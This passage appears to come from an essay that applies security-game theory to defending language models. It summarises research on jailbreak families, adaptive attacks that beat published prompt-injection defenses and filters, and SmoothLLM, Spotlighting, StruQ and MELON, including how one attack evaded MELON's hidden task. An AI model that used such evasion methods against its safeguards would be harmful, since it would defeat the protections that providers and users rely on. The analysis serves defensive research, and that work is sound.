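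Attack families, such as role-play or disguising a request as computer code, are more like the roads into the airport than its terminals, because the attacker only wants to get through and doesn't care which family works. Success rates can vary widely within a family. In Luo and Han's results, four attacks that disguise the request in some other format succeeded on 60, 24, 0 and 0 percent of harmful requests to Claude Sonnet 4, with up to 36 attempts each. The family's average is 21 percent, but an attacker would use the attack that succeeded on 60 percent.

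Jailbreak families also go out of date. Three attacks that ask the model to adopt a persona succeeded on 33 to 64 percent of requests in five of their six pairings with Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, but on no more than 1 percent of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Requests with no jailbreak succeeded more often on those two models. Attackers also invent new families, whereas someone planning to attack an airport cannot quickly add a new road into it.

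A mistake in the list can matter more than a mistake in the calculation. Sinha and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards. Each cell shows the payoffs when the target is guarded and unguarded, in that order.

| Target | Defender | Attacker | Best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 | 50% |
| 2 | −1, −2 | −4, 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 0, −3 | −4, 4 | 50% |
| 4 | −2, −10 | −5, 10 | 67% |

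With this coverage, the attacker's expected payoff is 0 at every target. He breaks ties in the defender's favor, so he attacks target 1 and she loses 0.5. But if target 4 is worth 11 to him when unguarded, instead of 10, he attacks it and she loses 4.67. If she had known the correct payoff, she could have kept her loss to about 0.51. A 10 percent error in one of the attacker's payoffs makes her loss about nine times as large because the computed plan leaves all four targets tied.

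Missing a target entirely is even worse. If there is a fifth target worth 3 to the attacker, a plan computed from the first four never guards it, and he gains 3 instead of 0. The error doesn't show up in the calculation, because every target included in it has the right coverage. For a language model, the missing target is a jailbreak that nobody has thought of yet.

Planning for a range of payoffs, as PAWS does, reduces the damage from wrong payoff estimates but can't add a missing target to the list of targets. Sinha and colleagues also mention methods that learn a rational attacker's payoffs by trying a series of plans and watching how he responds, but these methods also start from a list of targets.

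Harm categories are more useful for dividing up human review. A provider knows how many reviewers it has, the categories are few, and a reviewer can recognize a harmful conversation even if its wording is new. Planners could reasonably use a patrol-style calculation to divide the reviewers' time among the categories, provided they test how much the result changes when the values change.

### Attackers who don't fit the model

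The quantal response model used for the Port of Boston weights each target by the exponential of its expected payoff. This works only if everyone agrees on what counts as one option. In the two-terminal airport with an even split and λ = 0.5, the attacker chooses the first terminal 78 percent of the time. If the planner lists the second terminal as ten separate gates, each with the old payoff, that figure falls to 26 percent, although nothing about the airport has changed. Airport planners can settle on a sensible list of targets, but listing the options is harder for a language model because a harmful request can be worded in any number of ways.

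The model also describes people who choose once among a few options and sometimes choose badly. Someone attacking a language model can run a program that tries hundreds of prompts and keeps improving the best ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against attackers of this kind. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, but most were for prompt injection.

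The researchers adapted their attacks to each defense. In the method they used most, one language model proposes new attacks after seeing the results of earlier ones, another scores the results, and the program keeps a varied set of promising attempts. In another method, they retrain the attacking model as the attack proceeds. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

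The original evaluations of most of the defenses reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. MetaSecAlign, a defense that trains the model on examples of attacks, let through 2 percent of a fixed set of attacks and 96 percent of the adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks also got past three of the four filters tested more than 90 percent of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71 percent of the time. In the filter tests, the search program had access to the filter's confidence score, which a real service would probably hide.

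The defenses failed more often on some models than on others. One of them, Spotlighting, marks trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded 99 percent of the time with Spotlighting and 100 percent without it. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the success rate from 75 to 47 percent, a real improvement but still far from safe.

The researchers compared people with the search program on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. For each combination, at least one participant succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69 percent of them with up to 800 queries per combination. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each combination and the program had only one run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the program.

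These results make the average attacker a poor basis for planning a defense. In the contest, at most 2.4 percent of submissions beat a defense called MELON on each of six language models, so a model of attacker behavior fitted to typical submissions would have predicted failure almost every time. But a provider has to worry about the best of several hundred people, particularly since everyone else can copy one person's jailbreak.

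Attackers can also improve during an attack, which a fixed λ can't describe. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models without added defenses against an automated attacker that learns from each round of attempts. A single attempt succeeded on about 8.5 percent of harmful requests on average. With 120 attempts, an attacker that did not learn reached 55.9 percent, and the one that learned reached 72.4 percent. The learning attacker did better in all 12 combinations of model and attack method.

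A provider that can't reliably model an attacker's mistakes has to assume the attacker makes few. Nasr and colleagues do this by giving their attackers knowledge of the defense and plenty of computing power, much as ARMOR is designed for a terrorist who always picks the best road. A behavioural model could still help with the many casual users who copy jailbreaks from the internet, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

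### Averaging and unpredictability in existing defenses

SmoothLLM, an early defense against jailbreaks, randomly changes some characters in several copies of a prompt and has the language model answer each copy. If most answers are refusals, the user gets a refusal. The idea was that small changes would break the strings of odd characters found by automated attacks, while the model could still understand ordinary questions with a few typos.

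This design combines two different things. It takes a vote among several answers, and it makes the changes impossible to predict. The effect of the vote is easy to calculate if each altered copy is independent:

| Share of altered copies on which the jailbreak works | Success with one copy | Success with a vote of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 8% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% |

Compared with using a single copy, voting stops a fragile jailbreak more often but a sturdy one less often. It also reduces the benefit of retries. If a jailbreak has a 30 percent chance of working on each copy, ten attempts succeed at least once 97 percent of the time with one copy, but 56 percent of the time with a vote of 11. The changes are equally unpredictable in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the vote.

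An adaptive attacker would look for a jailbreak that works on more than half of the copies. He doesn't need to know which characters the service will change, because he can make similar changes himself and keep the wordings that still work. Such changes may affect a persuasive request in ordinary language as little as they affect a harmless question.

The same thing happened earlier with image classifiers. Lucas and colleagues describe a defense that altered images at random, and its inventors attributed its strength to the randomness. Attackers later overcame it by applying the same kind of random changes while designing their attack.

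In the fixed-noise tests described earlier, randomized smoothing, the closest image counterpart of SmoothLLM, hardly needed unpredictability. Lucas and colleagues attribute its strength to combining several classifications of slightly different pictures. DiffPure needed some unpredictability, but alternating among only three noise patterns restored all of its robustness. This suggests that a language-model defense may need only a little variety, though image tests can't show how much.

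Changing the prompt has given weak protection in more recent tests, at least when the change is the same every time. Luo and Han tried four methods that add standard text, such as a reminder to behave responsibly. Used alone, these methods reduced attack success by 2 to 18 percent, and the best combination reduced it by 31 percent. The small input filter reduced it by 54 percent and did less damage to ordinary answers.

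Randomized prompt formats use unpredictability without averaging. Shkolnikov's 2026 system, described earlier, marks each block of text with a random string so that an attacker can't forge a trusted block. This addresses a weakness that Nasr and colleagues exploited in StruQ, which trains the model to separate instructions from data. Their attacks on it often worked by imitating system-level instructions. But their successful attacks on another defense, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, presented the harmful action as a step the user's task required. These attacks don't need to forge a marker, so randomizing it doesn't stop them.

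MELON runs the model once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a hidden task, an instruction to summarize the outside material. If the model tries to take the same action both times, the outside material probably contains an injected command. On one Llama model, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without details of this design and 95 percent of the time with them. The attack that used those details included an instruction to ignore the injected command if the model was summarizing. Drawing a different harmless task for each request might defeat that trick, since the attacker would no longer know which task to name. It would not by itself stop the attacks that already worked without details of the hidden task.
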